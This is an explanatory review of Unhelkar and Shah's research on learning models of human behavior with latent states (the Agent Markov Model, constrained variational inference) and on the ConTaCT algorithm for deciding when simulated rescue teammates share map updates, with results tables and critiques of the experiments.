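# Vaibhav Unhelkar and Julie Shah on Modeling Human Behavior and Robot Communication

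## What a robot can and cannot learn by watching a person

Human-robot collaboration is the part of robotics that deals with robots working beside people on a shared task. For example, a person might make sandwiches at a kitchen counter while a robot arm hands over the ingredients. Because the arm takes time to move, the person has to wait if it stays still until they reach for the bread. If it moves early and guesses wrong, it brings lettuce the person doesn't want yet or ends up where their hand is about to go. So the robot has to act on a prediction of the person's next move, which requires some model of that person.

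In *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Unhelkar (2020) draws the same requirement from research on human teams, whose members model one another's tasks and behavior and adapt their plans accordingly. Building such a model by hand is slow. CobotSAM, a robot that carries parts along a car assembly line, took a team of developers two years, and a model of the workers' movements was only one of its components. Learning by trial and error with a live partner is even less practical, since a robot typically needs tens of thousands of practice episodes. Watching people takes much less effort, so it is worth knowing how much a robot can learn from it.

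Vaibhav Unhelkar wrote that 2020 work as a doctoral dissertation at MIT under Julie Shah, who directs MIT's Interactive Robotics Group. Shah has headed the university's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics since May 2024 (Gallagher, 2024, *Julie Shah named head of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics*). Unhelkar is now an assistant professor of computer science at Rice University and leads Rice HCAIR, a group there that studies human-centered AI and robotics.

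Unhelkar and Shah had published together on robotic assistants and on predicting where a walking person will go before they presented ConTaCT in 2016. ConTaCT is an algorithm that team members use to decide whether to send each other messages. Their 2018 technical report is about what an observer can infer from watching. In 2019 they published a paper on constrained variational inference, a way to add expert knowledge to the observations, and another with Shen Li on AdaCoRL, which plans a robot's actions from a learned model of the person. In 2020 they and Li presented CommPlan, which plans actions and spoken messages together.

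### States, policies and what the camera misses

Most of this work describes a task as a sequence of states and actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person's hand is and which sandwiches are finished. An action is what the person does next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

The description has the Markov property if the present state and action contain everything from the past that affects the next state. A state that recorded only the hand's position would not be enough, because whether the knife goes back to the butter depends on whether the bread is already buttered. Adding the sandwich's progress to the state fixes this. In principle, adding the missing information always works, though the number of states may become very large.

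A robot's sensors record an execution trace, which is the sequence of observable situations and the actions the person took in them. The trace does not include latent states, which are factors the robot cannot observe but that affect the person's choices, such as their current goal, workload, or trust in the robot.

### The Agent Markov Model

Unhelkar and Shah (2018), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification*, set out a model in which actions depend on observable and latent states together. They call it the Agent Markov Model. It has seven parts:

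- S, the set of observable states s.
- X, the set of latent states x.
- A, the set of actions a.
- bx, the probability of each latent state at the start.
- Ts(s′|s,a), the probability that the observable state s becomes s′ after action a.
- Tx(x′|x,s,a), the probability that the latent state x becomes x′ when the person takes action a in s.
- π(a|s,x), the policy.

The observer knows S, A and Ts, and has to work out the rest. The whole situation changes from one step to the next with probability

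Ts(s′|s,a) · Tx(x′|x,s,a).

For example, an agent might walk on a grid with a visible position, s, and a hidden goal, x. The goal does not appear in Ts because it affects the agent's position only through the steps the agent chooses. Position and action do appear in Tx because arriving at a place often makes an agent pick a new goal.

A simple example shows how such a model makes predictions. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a sink at the left end and a refrigerator at the right. Each is equally likely to be the agent's goal, which stays fixed, and the agent steps toward it nine times out of ten. Before the agent moves, an observer would estimate the probability of a step to the right as 0.5. One step to the right raises the probability that the refrigerator is the goal to 0.9. A second raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the probability of a third step to the right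 is then about 0.89.

The original model uses a single variable for everything hidden. *Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022) splits that variable into several, so that a pedestrian's path can depend on both the bus stop she wants and the side of the road she prefers.

### Why traces alone do not settle the model

The corridor example was easy because the observer already had the list of goals and the policy. Unhelkar and Shah illustrate the harder problem, where the observer has neither, with a transit line of five stations, A to E.

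Alice thinks of her trips by destination, which is A when she is going to work and E when she is going home. Bob thinks of his as either inbound toward the city center, C, or outbound away from it. One day both start at E. Alice rides to work at A, and Bob rides in to C and then out to A. They pass through the same stations and take the same actions, but Alice's latent state stays the same for the whole trip, while Bob's changes at C.

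Two different models can produce identical execution traces, which the report labels Claim 1. The probability of a trace under a model is a sum over all possible sequences of latent states. The term for each sequence is the starting probability multiplied by the policy and the two transition probabilities at each step. Because the sum removes the latent states, a trace can have the same probability under a model with a single lasting goal as under one with two goals and a switch between them.

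One trip is little evidence, and a longer record would sometimes distinguish the two passengers. If Bob rode from E to C one day and then back to E, a fixed goal of A could not explain it. But if he always happens to continue to the far side, more trips of the same kind will not help.

Confusing Alice with Bob does not matter if the robot only has to guess the next station on the usual trip. It matters at C, because a robot that mistakes Bob for Alice will be unprepared the first time he turns around there. If it mistakes Alice for Bob, it will allow for a turn that she has no reason to make.

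Unhelkar and Shah (2019), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*, aim for accurate predictions and also for what they call model alignment, which is how closely a learned model matches the process that produces the behavior. The term does not refer to agreement of values, as "alignment" usually does in discussions of AI.

### Asking the person

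If several models fit the traces, the observer needs another source of information. The remedy in the 2018 report is to ask the person a few well-chosen questions.

A sampling algorithm first cuts the traces into stretches and groups them into clusters, one for each distinct way of behaving. Its prior (a hierarchical Dirichlet process) leaves the number of clusters open, so nobody has to specify in advance how many goals the person might have. A single cluster means the algorithm has found no sign of a latent state. If there is more than one, something unobserved appears to be influencing the person's choices, and each sample is a complete candidate model with its own latent states, Tx and policy. Unhelkar and Shah drew 20 candidates in their tests.

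The observer has to ask about actions and situations, which both sides can see, because the number in "latent state 2" is only the algorithm's label. Every question therefore has the same form: can your latent state change when you take this action in this situation? A developer would have to put that into everyday words, for instance by asking a passenger whether their plan ever changes when they ride on from C. Alice would say no and Bob would say yes, so one answer would distinguish them, which was not possible from the trace.

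To choose among the possible questions, the observer computes for each question q the quantity

H(M|q) = −Σ Pr(M,r) ln Pr(M|r),

where the sum runs over the candidate models M and the two possible answers r. This is the uncertainty about the model that should remain, on average, once the answer is in. The observer asks the question that makes it smallest. Because every candidate implies a definite yes or no, that is the question on which the candidates divide most evenly, counting each by its current probability. The answer eliminates the candidates that contradict it. If none survives, the sampler runs again with the answers as constraints and produces a new set.

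A weakness of the report's scheme is that it treats every answer as correct. People cannot always describe their own decisions accurately. Someone who misunderstands the question, or has never noticed that they change plans at C, can eliminate the true model with one reply.

Unhelkar and Shah tested the method in simulation, where the true model is known, so the error can be measured. They started with the transit line. Even with only two latent states and three actions (ride east, ride west, wait), its model can have up to 20 free parameters in the policy and 30 in Tx. The simulated passenger had two or three stations to visit on each trip, and the observer saw ten trips in each of ten trials. The sampler found more than one latent state every time. The researchers then tested the choice of questions separately, making sure that the true model was among the candidates. The method needed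 1.7 questions on average to identify it, compared with 3.0 when questions were picked at random.

A harder version dropped that guarantee and allowed four questions, with new candidates after each answer. Error was the number of state-action pairs for which the estimated model was wrong about whether the latent state could change. The best candidate averaged 4.7 errors without questions and 1.6 with them.

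The other simulation reversed the usual roles by having the observer model a robot that helped a factory worker carry a heavy part between two depots. The robot's latent states were whether it was busy and whether it had correctly understood the worker's request. These states changed at random, which made them harder to recover. Four questions reduced the average error from 7.1 pairs to 4.1, with most of the improvement coming from the first two.

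These reductions are real, but they are in errors about when the latent state can change. The questions are about exactly that, so some improvement was to be expected. The measure does not show how much better the learned policy predicts the next action, which is what matters for a robot at a kitchen counter. No person answered questions in either test. Both simulated agents also had latent states, so the tests cannot show how often the sampler would report one in somebody whose behavior has no hidden cause.

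Some limits would remain even with perfect answers. The method can establish that there are two latent states, but it can't label one of them "going to work". It also merges any two goals that lead to the same behavior, which doesn't harm prediction as long as the behavior stays the same.

An expert can also resolve the ambiguity by supplying the missing part. In their extended model, Orlov-Savko and colleagues take the latent states and their transition probabilities as given and learn only the policy. Alice and Bob can then be distinguished, but only because the expert has already specified when each of them changes plans.

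### The contrast with inverse reinforcement learning

A more familiar way to model people in robotics is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behavior. The reward is a numerical score that the person is supposedly trying to maximize. Inferring it requires an assumption about how people choose actions given a reward, usually that they choose the best action or nearly the best one.

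The Agent Markov Model has no reward. Its policy is a set of probabilities, which can describe someone who forgets the mustard, takes the long way around the counter out of habit, or wanders with no goal. Unhelkar's stated reason for modeling the policy directly is that people may not behave rationally, and a model that assumes they do will be wrong about them when they don't.

The Agent Markov Model also improves on inverse reinforcement learning because a change of goal can depend on what the person is doing and where. Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning already allow for several hidden goals, but according to Unhelkar and Shah, they treat the switch from one goal to another as independent of both. In a kitchen, for example, closing the refrigerator door with the cheese in hand is a fairly good sign that fetching the cheese is no longer the goal.

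The ambiguity remains even when the model leaves out the reward. Unhelkar and Shah note a parallel with inverse reinforcement learning, where different rewards can account for the same behavior.

The model mostly loses the ability to generalize. A reward gives a reason for the behavior, and that reason carries over to new circumstances. If someone moves the refrigerator to the other wall, a planner given the person's goal of reaching it can compute the new path at once. A table of action probabilities learned in the old layout doesn't help until the robot has watched the person in the new one. The table also has a separate entry for every combination of observable and latent state, and the robot has to learn them all from the traces, whereas a reward and the assumption of rationality fill in most of them without more data. With only a few recordings of a person who does behave sensibly, inverse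 reinforcement learning may well predict better.

A developer who knows something about the person's reward can still build it into the Agent Markov Model as a prior on the policy. Learning from the traces can then correct the prior where the person's behavior differs from it.

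## Learning a model of behavior from observations and partial knowledge

A prior can express only some of what a developer knows about a person, because it has a fixed mathematical form that many useful facts don't fit. Someone who has watched a cook for weeks may know that once the ham is on the bread, she reaches for the cheese about half the time. Unhelkar points out that building such a fact into the prior might require the developer to rework the learning procedure as well, and most developers are not statisticians. Constrained variational inference, which Unhelkar and Shah presented in 2019, lets the developer state the fact as an equation without changing the rest of the procedure.

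### The inputs

The algorithm uses execution traces and the known parts of the Agent Markov Model to estimate the rest of the model, including the latent-state transitions Tx. The developer can help in two ways.

A local hint marks whether the latent state changed between one step and the next in a particular trace, and it is right with probability pc. People can often give this kind of hint when they can't give a full label, because someone watching a recording can see that a cook has changed plans without being able to name either plan.

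A global hint is about the person's behavior in general. It is an estimate of one or more of the probabilities in Tx, such as the cook's even chance of going for the cheese after the ham.

### Estimating sequences and parameters in turn

As in the 2018 report, the prior on the latent states is a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which leaves their number open. It can be pictured as breaking up a stick of length 1. The first latent state gets a piece of the stick, the second gets a piece of what remains, and so on without end. The length of each piece represents how common that state is overall. The pieces soon become tiny, so a few states account for nearly all the behavior unless more are needed to explain the traces. Each row of Tx gives the probabilities of the next latent state after a given latent state, situation and action, and every row has a prior centered on the same lengths. A goal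 that appears after one action can therefore appear again after another, rather than being treated as a new goal. In practice, the programmer also sets a maximum number of states.

Both the latent sequence behind each trace and the model's parameters are now unknown. Either would be easy to estimate given the other, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two.

To estimate the sequences, the algorithm makes a forward pass through each trace to gather the evidence up to each step, and a backward pass to gather the evidence after it. Together they give the probability of every latent state at that step. Bob's turn at station C, for example, is evidence of what he was planning before he got there.

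At this point, the algorithm applies local hints by multiplying the probability of each possible transition by pc if it agrees with the hint and by 1 − pc if it doesn't. Suppose the trace alone gives a 0.2 probability that the goal changed at some step, and a hint with pc = 0.9 marks a change there. The probability becomes 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

The algorithm estimates the parameters from counts. In each row of Tx, every possible next state i has a weight λ(i) equal to its prior weight plus the expected number of transitions to i in the estimated sequences. The estimated probability of i is λ(i) divided by the sum of the weights. The algorithm estimates the policy and the starting probabilities the same way. It repeats the two steps until the evidence lower bound, a score for how well the estimates account for the traces and the prior together, stops rising.

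### What the constraint does

Global hints change only the counting step. If an expert puts the probability of moving to latent state k at θk, the algorithm has to choose weights that satisfy

λ(k) = θk · Σλ(i).

Suppose the cook's next goal after the ham is the cheese, the mustard or a napkin. Each has a prior weight of 1, and the expected counts from the traces are 5, 1 and 1. Without a hint from the expert, adding these gives weights of 6, 2 and 2, so the cheese has a probability of 0.6. If the expert sets that probability to 0.5, the cheese's weight must equal the sum of the other two. The weights (4, 2, 2), (6, 3, 3) and (6, 4, 2) all satisfy this.

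The constraint therefore fixes the probability of the cheese, but not how the mustard and the napkin divide the other half or how large the weights are in total. Larger weights mean a more confident estimate. A numerical optimizer looks for the permitted weights with the highest evidence lower bound, so the traces still influence whatever the expert didn't specify. This is slower than adding up counts, but it is only necessary for rows with a hint.

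In his dissertation, Unhelkar extends the method to four kinds of knowledge about Tx or the policy: the ratio of two probabilities, the value of a single probability, an upper limit on it, or a lower limit. A developer who is 95 percent sure that a driver won't take some action at a red light can cap the probability of that action at 0.05.

Evidence in the trace can override a wrong local hint, because pc allows for error, but it can't override a wrong equation. If an equation sets the probability that the cook goes for the cheese at 0.5, and the true figure is 0.9, the estimate will stay at 0.5 even after recordings of a thousand more sandwiches. An ordinary prior would have shifted toward the data. An expert with doubts would do better to supply a loose upper or lower limit than an exact value.

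### Line World and Highway

Unhelkar and Shah tested the method on two simulated agents. For each one, they wrote a complete model, generated traces from it, withheld the parts the algorithm had to learn, and compared its estimates with the original model.

In Line World, an agent moves along a row of five cells by stepping left, stepping right or waiting. Its goal is one end of the row, and it switches goals after arriving. The algorithm received five traces of 20 steps. The local hint marked goal changes in two of the traces with 90 percent accuracy. The global hint specified a randomly chosen part of the row where the agent never switched goals.

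Highway has two lanes, a shoulder on each side, several civilian cars and a police car. The algorithm had to learn the police car's behavior. The police car drives normally until two cars seem to be racing, then pursues one of them until catching it. The observable state has 200 possible values and consists of the police car's lane and its distances to other cars. Each trace was 40 steps long, so five traces would provide only one observation per state on average.

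The researchers measured errors in the latent states by normalized Hamming distance, the fraction of steps at which the inferred state differs from the true one. The algorithm numbers states arbitrarily, so the researchers first matched its states to the true ones in the way that gave the fewest errors.

For the policy they used a weighted Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence between a true distribution p and an estimate p̂ is Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p̂(a)], which is zero when the two are the same. The weighted version averages this over situations according to how often each occurs in the data:

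wKL(π, π̂) = Σ q(s,x) · KL(π(·|s,x) ‖ π̂(·|s,x)),

where q(s,x) is the relative frequency of observable state s with latent state x. Similar averages measure the errors in Tx and bx. To get a sense of the scale, take an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation. A model with an error of 1.08 gives that action a probability of about 0.34, and a model with an error of 0.19 gives it about 0.83.

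The external baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that actions with better long-run results are exponentially more probable. It has no latent states, so only its policy error is defined. The results are averages over 25 trials, and lower values are better.

| | Maximum-entropy IRL | Traces only | With local hint | With global hint | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
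| **Line World** | | | | | |
| Latent states, new traces | – | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Transitions Tx | – | 2.01 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Policy | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Initial state bx | – | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| **Highway** | | | | | |
| Latent states, new traces | – | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Transitions Tx | – | 2.11 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Policy | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
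| Initial state bx | – | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.58 |

The hints contained nothing about the policy, yet the policy error in Line World fell from 0.77 to 0.19 when the algorithm had both. Because the algorithm estimates everything jointly, a better estimate of when the goal changed lets it determine which steps to the left belong to which goal.

The case for learning latent states from traces alone is much weaker. In Line World, the algorithm got the goal wrong at 53 percent of the steps in new traces, even though there were only two goals. Its policy error was 0.77, compared with 1.08 for a method without latent states, but that method is a weak baseline because it has to fit one reward to an agent that keeps reversing direction. A table of how often the agent took each action in each cell would have been a stronger baseline. With two goals and enough data, the table's error can't exceed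 ln 2, or about 0.69, which is below the algorithm's 0.77.

In Highway, adding both hints to the traces reduced the error in the starting state only from 1.67 to 1.58. Each trace has just one starting point, and marking later changes does little to identify it. With the local hint already included, adding the global hint reduced the error in inferring Highway's latent states only from 0.44 to 0.42. It did reduce the error in Tx, the part of the model it describes, from 1.12 to 0.64.

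These experiments show that the algorithm can use good hints, but not how it handles an expert's mistakes, because the researchers generated the hints from the true model and the only errors were random ones at a known rate. Neither experiment had human participants. Four of the five methods compared were versions of the researchers' own algorithm. Unhelkar says this is because earlier methods can't use such hints and several of the measures are undefined for models without latent states. That is a fair reason, but versions of inverse reinforcement learning with hidden goals existed, and one of those would have made a stronger comparison on policy error.

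### Recorded sandwich-making

Unhelkar's dissertation adds a test closer to the intended use. The task was to make four sandwiches in a mock kitchen with a pantry, two cooking stations and two wrapping stations. Sandwiches with ketchup had to go into red napkins and those with mustard into yellow ones. The latent state was the person's intent, meaning which of the five places they were heading for or working at. Since the task determines these places, the algorithm didn't have to discover the number of latent states.

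The first experiment used a simulated cook and 16 training traces of about 200 steps each. With every step labeled (about 3,200 labels), the learned model inferred the wrong intent at 0.2 percent of the steps in new traces. Without labels, it was wrong at 30.8 percent. Labeling four traces, or about 800 steps, reduced the error to 1.0 percent. Adding about 20 constraints on the order and minimum duration of the activities reduced it to 0.2 percent, which matched full labeling with a quarter of the labels. Most of the improvement came from the labels, with the constraints accounting for only 0.8 percentage points.

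The human data came from participants who wore a glove with LEDs while a motion-capture system tracked their arm. Annotators labeled the intent in 12 recordings for training and three for testing. On the test recordings, the error was 2.7 percent with full labels, 34.1 percent with none, and 4.5 percent with some labels and constraints.

This is good evidence that a few labels and some knowledge of the recipe can replace most of the annotation in a task with fixed places and a fairly fixed order. But there were only three test recordings, and Unhelkar doesn't report a result for the partial labels without the constraints, so we can't tell from the human data what the constraints contributed. The true intent was also an annotator's judgment. Nobody has access to the true model of a real cook, so model alignment can't be measured. The score is for identifying the intent at each moment of a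 recording, not for predicting the next movement.

### Later models

Unhelkar names three limits of the method. It can find latent states but can't interpret them, it allows only one latent variable, and it stores the policy and Tx as tables, which become unmanageable when there are many states.

The Factorial Agent Markov Model of 2022 addresses the second limit by allowing several latent variables. Orlov-Savko and colleagues tested it on simulated agents, including a first responder who retrieves objects from an area with radioactive patches. Urgency determines whether the responder avoids the patches, and fatigue makes the responder's choices less rational. They compared it with the original model, which they gave a single latent variable with one value for each of the six combinations of urgency and fatigue. When the latent states changed over time and a quarter of the 100 training sequences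 were labeled, the original model's error in identifying the latent state was 0.75, and the new model's was 0.23.

Both models almost always ranked the correct action as most probable, with little difference between them. In a harder version, where the responder could also send a drone and trust in the drone was a latent variable, the original model ranked the wrong action first in 9 percent of situations, compared with 11 percent for the other model, but its full set of action probabilities was less accurate. A variable with six values can represent everything that two variables with two and three values can, so the gap in identifying latent states must come from the estimation or the scoring. Splitting the variable makes the result easier to read, but these tests give little reason to expect better predictions of what someone will do next. Orlov-Savko and colleagues regard the lack of human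 data as their main limitation.

One latent variable is still sometimes enough. *Socratic* (2025), a system that coaches human teams, uses the Agent Markov Model with intent as the only latent state. Its developers acknowledge that beliefs and other cognitive states may also matter, but leave them out to keep the design simple.

Neural networks can replace the tables. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, Seo and Unhelkar (2025) present DTIL, which learns a policy for each team member and a rule for choosing the next subtask. Like the 2019 method, it alternates between two steps. It infers the most probable subtasks behind each demonstration, then adjusts the networks so that simulated agents reach the same situations and act in the same way about as often as the demonstrators. Unlike methods that use tables, DTIL can handle continuous observations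 and teams of five.

BTIL, an earlier table-based extension of the Agent Markov Model to teams, was better than DTIL at recognizing what agents were doing. In a two-agent task called Movers, with labels on a fifth of the demonstrations, BTIL identified the agents' current subtask about 90 percent of the time and DTIL 78 percent. DTIL was better at imitation, matching the demonstrators' average score of −99 while BTIL scored −150. A robot that has to anticipate a partner depends more on recognizing what the partner is doing than on imitating it. All the demonstrators in these tests were artificial agents.

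Nobody in this line of work has found a way to interpret latent states without help. Seo and Unhelkar note that without labels they can't connect the learned values to actual subtasks, and in *Socratic*, an annotator labels some of the recordings. The later methods also require a list of the possible latent states in advance, replacing the open-ended prior used in 2019. Such a list is reasonable when the task determines the possible states, as in the kitchen, but it can't include motives the developer hasn't thought of.

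Unhelkar's group at Rice has also returned to partial specification, but to shape an agent's own behavior rather than to model a person's. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn written instructions into rewards for training the agent, so an expert can write a sentence where the 2019 method needed an equation. One reward covers which subtask to do next, and the other covers how to do it.

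The best recent test of how well a model with a changing latent variable predicts people's actions comes from another group, at Seoul National University. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) keep the reward but let the number of steps a person plans ahead vary with the situation. They recorded 52 people playing a street-crossing game and used existing data from 47 people in a driving game. In episodes held out of training, their model's top choice matched the person's action 64.7 percent of the time in the first game and 71.8 percent in the second. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight scored 54.9 and 62.9 percent.

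The ambiguity from the transit line remains because, as Kim and colleagues point out, different combinations of a reward and a way of planning can produce the same behavior. They choose among these combinations by assuming that each person has one reward and a limited planning depth. Their better predictions suggest the assumption is useful, but don't establish that people really planned that many steps ahead.

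## Deciding when to send a message in simulated rescue teams

A robot doesn't have to learn a model of its teammates if it already knows their goals and how they plan. Unhelkar and Shah assumed this easier case in *ConTaCT* (2016), three years before their work on partial specification, to study when teammates should communicate. A team is crossing an area with an inaccurate map, and each member discovers different mistakes in it. Every message carries a penalty, so the members have to decide which discoveries are worth passing on.

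### The rescue task

In the simulation, a team of responders has to reach a person whose location they all know. The area is a grid of free cells and obstacles. Everyone starts with the same map, but it predates the disaster, so parts of it are wrong. A responder can see its own position and the true state of the neighboring cells, but it can't see its teammates.

A message goes to the whole team and arrives within one time step. It always contains the sender's map, with marks on the parts the sender knows to be accurate, along with the sender's position, planned route and beliefs about where the others are.

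A responder loses 1 point for each time step before it reaches the person, a fixed amount for each message it sends, and a million points if it misses the deadline. The team's reward is the reward of its worst-off member:

team reward = min(reward of member 1, …, reward of member n).

Unhelkar and Shah chose the minimum because the rescue counts as complete only when everyone has arrived.

Most earlier methods for deciding when robots should communicate required the probability that an action would fail or a sensor would be wrong, which nobody knows after an earthquake. ConTaCT instead assumes that every action works and every observation is correct, so the map is the only unknown. According to MIT News' *Enabling human-robot rescue teams* (February 2016), another reason for the simplification is that planning for failed actions while also mapping the area would take too long.

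### Keeping quiet, replanning or telling everyone

Each responder maintains its own map and an estimate of every teammate's position, route and map. Suppose responder A is tracking teammate B. At each time step, A moves its estimate of B's position one cell along B's expected route and works out what B would see from there, assuming A's own map is correct. A then runs the team's shared route planner on its estimate of B's map to predict whether B would change course. If B sends a message, A replaces its estimates of B's position and route with those in the message.

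If nothing a responder sees changes its map, it carries on. Otherwise it estimates the team reward for three options:

- α: keep the old plan.
- β: replan without telling anyone.
- γ: replan and send a message, so that the others replan too.

The responder chooses the option with the highest value. In a tie, it prefers α to β and β to γ, which keeps replanning and messages to a minimum.

In an invented example, A and B are both heading for the same passage when A finds it blocked. If A keeps its old plan, it will miss the deadline, so α is about −1 million. A would lose 13 points by taking a detour. B will lose 18 points if it discovers the block itself, or 14 if A warns it. If A replans silently, A ends up with −13 and B with −18, so β is −18.

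The value of γ depends on the message cost. If the cost is 1, A and B both end up with −14, so γ is −14 and A sends the warning. If the cost is 6, A ends up with −19 and B with −14, so γ is −19 and A replans silently.

A message's cost reduces only the sender's reward, so it lowers the team reward only if it leaves the sender with the lowest reward in the team. In the example, a cost below 1 has no effect. A cost between 1 and 5 reduces γ, but A still sends the message. At exactly 5, sending and not sending tie, and A stays silent.

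Taking the minimum also means that a warning has no value unless it helps whoever is worst off. If A lost 20 points by taking its detour, A would stay silent even if messages carried no penalty, and B would walk four extra steps. That makes sense if the rescue can't begin until A arrives, but in a real emergency the first responder on the scene could start helping. Unhelkar and Shah note that the same three-way comparison would work with other definitions of team reward.

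### Results on random grids

Unhelkar and Shah tested ConTaCT on randomly generated grids. On average, a fifth of the cells were obstacles, and the starting map mislabeled 30 percent of the cells. If errors were equally likely everywhere, about four in five would be free cells marked as blocked, so responders would often discover openings rather than obstacles.

The researchers used two baselines. In the first, the responders never communicated. In the second, called "re-plan only on communication", a responder could use a discovery only after telling the whole team. The second baseline is based on an earlier algorithm, DEC-COMM, and keeps everyone's behavior predictable, but it requires a message even when the discovery matters only to the sender.

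Each message total below is the sum over all trials for that row. Rows for the two smaller grids cover 50 trials each, and rows for the largest grid cover 20.

| Grid and team | Message cost | Success, ConTaCT | Success, replan only on communication | Success, no messages | Messages, ConTaCT | Messages, replan only on communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, two responders | 0 | 84% | 86% | 84% | 9 | 46 |
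| | 1 | 84% | 86% | 84% | 5 | 45 |
| | 2 | 84% | 86% | 84% | 5 | 43 |
| 10×10, five responders | 0 | 70% | 78% | 52% | 43 | 112 |
| | 1 | 70% | 78% | 52% | 32 | 95 |
| | 2 | 70% | 78% | 52% | 29 | 93 |
| 25×25, five responders | 1 | 35% | 40% | 35% | 21 | 53 |

The paper's discussion gives 43 and 112 messages for the 10×10 grids with a message cost of 1, but those numbers match the table row for a cost of 0. With a cost of 1, the totals were 32 and 95. The claimed reduction of more than 60 percent holds in every row.

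On the 10×10 grids, teams using ConTaCT made 35 successful rescues, compared with 26 for teams that never communicated. On the 5×5 and 25×25 grids, they succeeded no more often than the silent teams. Five responders spread over the 625 cells of a 25×25 grid may rarely cross the same ground, so one responder's discoveries would be of little use to another. The three rows for 10×10 grids aren't separate confirmations, since their identical success rates suggest that the researchers used the same 50 grids each time.

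ConTaCT compares less favorably with the baseline that sends more messages. On the 10×10 grids, with a message cost of 1, ConTaCT sent 63 fewer messages but completed four fewer rescues, or about one fewer rescue for every 16 messages saved. A difference of four trials out of 50 could be chance, though the baseline also completed more rescues on the other two grid sizes. If the difference is real, ConTaCT did worse by the paper's own scoring, in which a failed rescue lowers the score as much as a million messages do. Unhelkar and Shah describe the average team reward as comparable, but only for tasks that all three methods completed.

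It is odd that a method designed to weigh messages against missed deadlines loses rescues this way. A responder should always warn a teammate it expects to miss the deadline otherwise, whether the message cost is 0 or 2, and the success rate didn't change with the cost. The lost rescues therefore probably come from bad predictions, which is plausible when A uses a partly wrong map to work out what B can see.

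The minimum could also contribute to the failures. If A believes B will fail whatever anyone does, all three options have the same value, and the tie-breaking rule makes A keep its old plan even if its own route is blocked. The paper doesn't break down the failures, so readers can't tell how often either problem occurred.

The deadlines were also loose for a task described as time-critical. Each equaled the number of cells in the grid, so responders on a 10×10 grid had 100 steps for a trip that would take at most 18 without obstacles. Many of the teams that failed may have been stuck rather than slow. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works when a few wasted steps would make a team miss its deadline.

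Later simulations by another group also found that choosing messages selectively doesn't always help. Alshehri, Miller and Sonenberg (2019), in *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning*, point out that ConTaCT handles communication separately from planning. In their model, informing a teammate is one of the actions the planner can choose. In a grid search, teams that never communicated needed on average 24 percent more actions than teams using this model, and in a task of finding and delivering blocks they needed 37 percent more. But in the scenario with unexpected blocked cells, which most resembles ConTaCT's, the silent teams did slightly better.

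### From simulated responders to people

Accepting fewer rescues in order to send fewer messages would make more sense if messages did more harm than the simulation assumed, as they might with people on the team. All the responders were simulated, and Shah told MIT News in 2016, "We haven't implemented it yet in human-robot teams." She was willing to bet that a human-robot team would "fail miserably" if the system kept giving the person irrelevant information, but noted that this had to wait for experiments with people. TechCentral.ie's *MIT tech could help robots and humans work together* (2016) reported that such tests would come next.

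Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne, who was not involved in the work and later coauthored the 2019 paper with Alshehri, also thought it could be useful in teams that include people. He told MIT News that human team members "are quickly overloaded if presented with too much information".

That is a reasonable concern, but the experiment didn't come close to testing it. Even with the talkative baseline, the five responders together sent only about two messages per rescue on the 10×10 grids. A person could cope with that, although perhaps not if each message contained a complete map. ConTaCT also penalizes the sender for each message, which doesn't fit this concern because the receiver is the one who has to read it.

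Shah's group did study communication in teams of people, in *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu, 2016). Thirteen teams of four had to find colored blocks in a simulated building and deliver them in order. The participants couldn't see or talk to one another and communicated through a menu of messages. On the task with the most complicated order, the five best teams had a higher ratio of messages about their next goals to updates on what had just happened than the five worst teams did. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that the content of messages matters as well as their number. In ConTaCT, every message has the same contents, so there is no choice about what to send.

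In *Anticipatory communication strategies for human robot team coordination*, a dissertation supervised by Shah, Butchibabu then used the data from those teams to train a model that chooses which type of message to send. Teams of two people and two software agents performed better when the agents used this model than when they only sent status updates. This is evidence that imitating people's communication can work in a mixed team, but the experiment didn't test ConTaCT's comparison of costs and benefits.

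More recent evidence supports part of Shah's hypothesis. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked the objects it had detected. The robot interrupted them an average of 10.7 times in ten minutes when it used a learned rule for requesting help, compared with 17.0 times under a rule with fixed thresholds. With the learned rule, the team also explored more ground (678 square meters versus 596), and participants reported a lower workload.

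But the sessions without alerts had the highest workload and the least ground explored, at 569 square meters. Participants said that alerts saved them from having to watch the robot continuously. *Help or Hindrance* (2025), a laboratory study of medical teams working with a robotic supply cart, similarly found that visual reminders and spoken help in finding supplies reduced workload compared with a robot that gave no feedback. A robot's message can therefore save a person's attention as well as use it up, which ConTaCT's fixed cost can't represent.

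ConTaCT would also predict teammates' movements less accurately if they were people. Its simulated responders know one another's goals and use the same route planner, but a firefighter might stop to help somebody else on the way or take a familiar corridor that isn't the shortest route. Once A is wrong about where B has gone, it is also wrong about what B has seen, and the error can persist until B sends a message. People are unlikely to send the labeled map, planned route and estimate of everyone's position that would correct it.

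The assumption of perfect sensing causes a different problem. When a responder receives a message, it replaces its own entry for every cell that the sender has marked as known, and marks those cells as known too. This is safe if observations are never wrong, but if a person mistook a smoke-filled corridor for a blocked one, the mistake would be marked as known on every map in the team, and later messages would repeat it.

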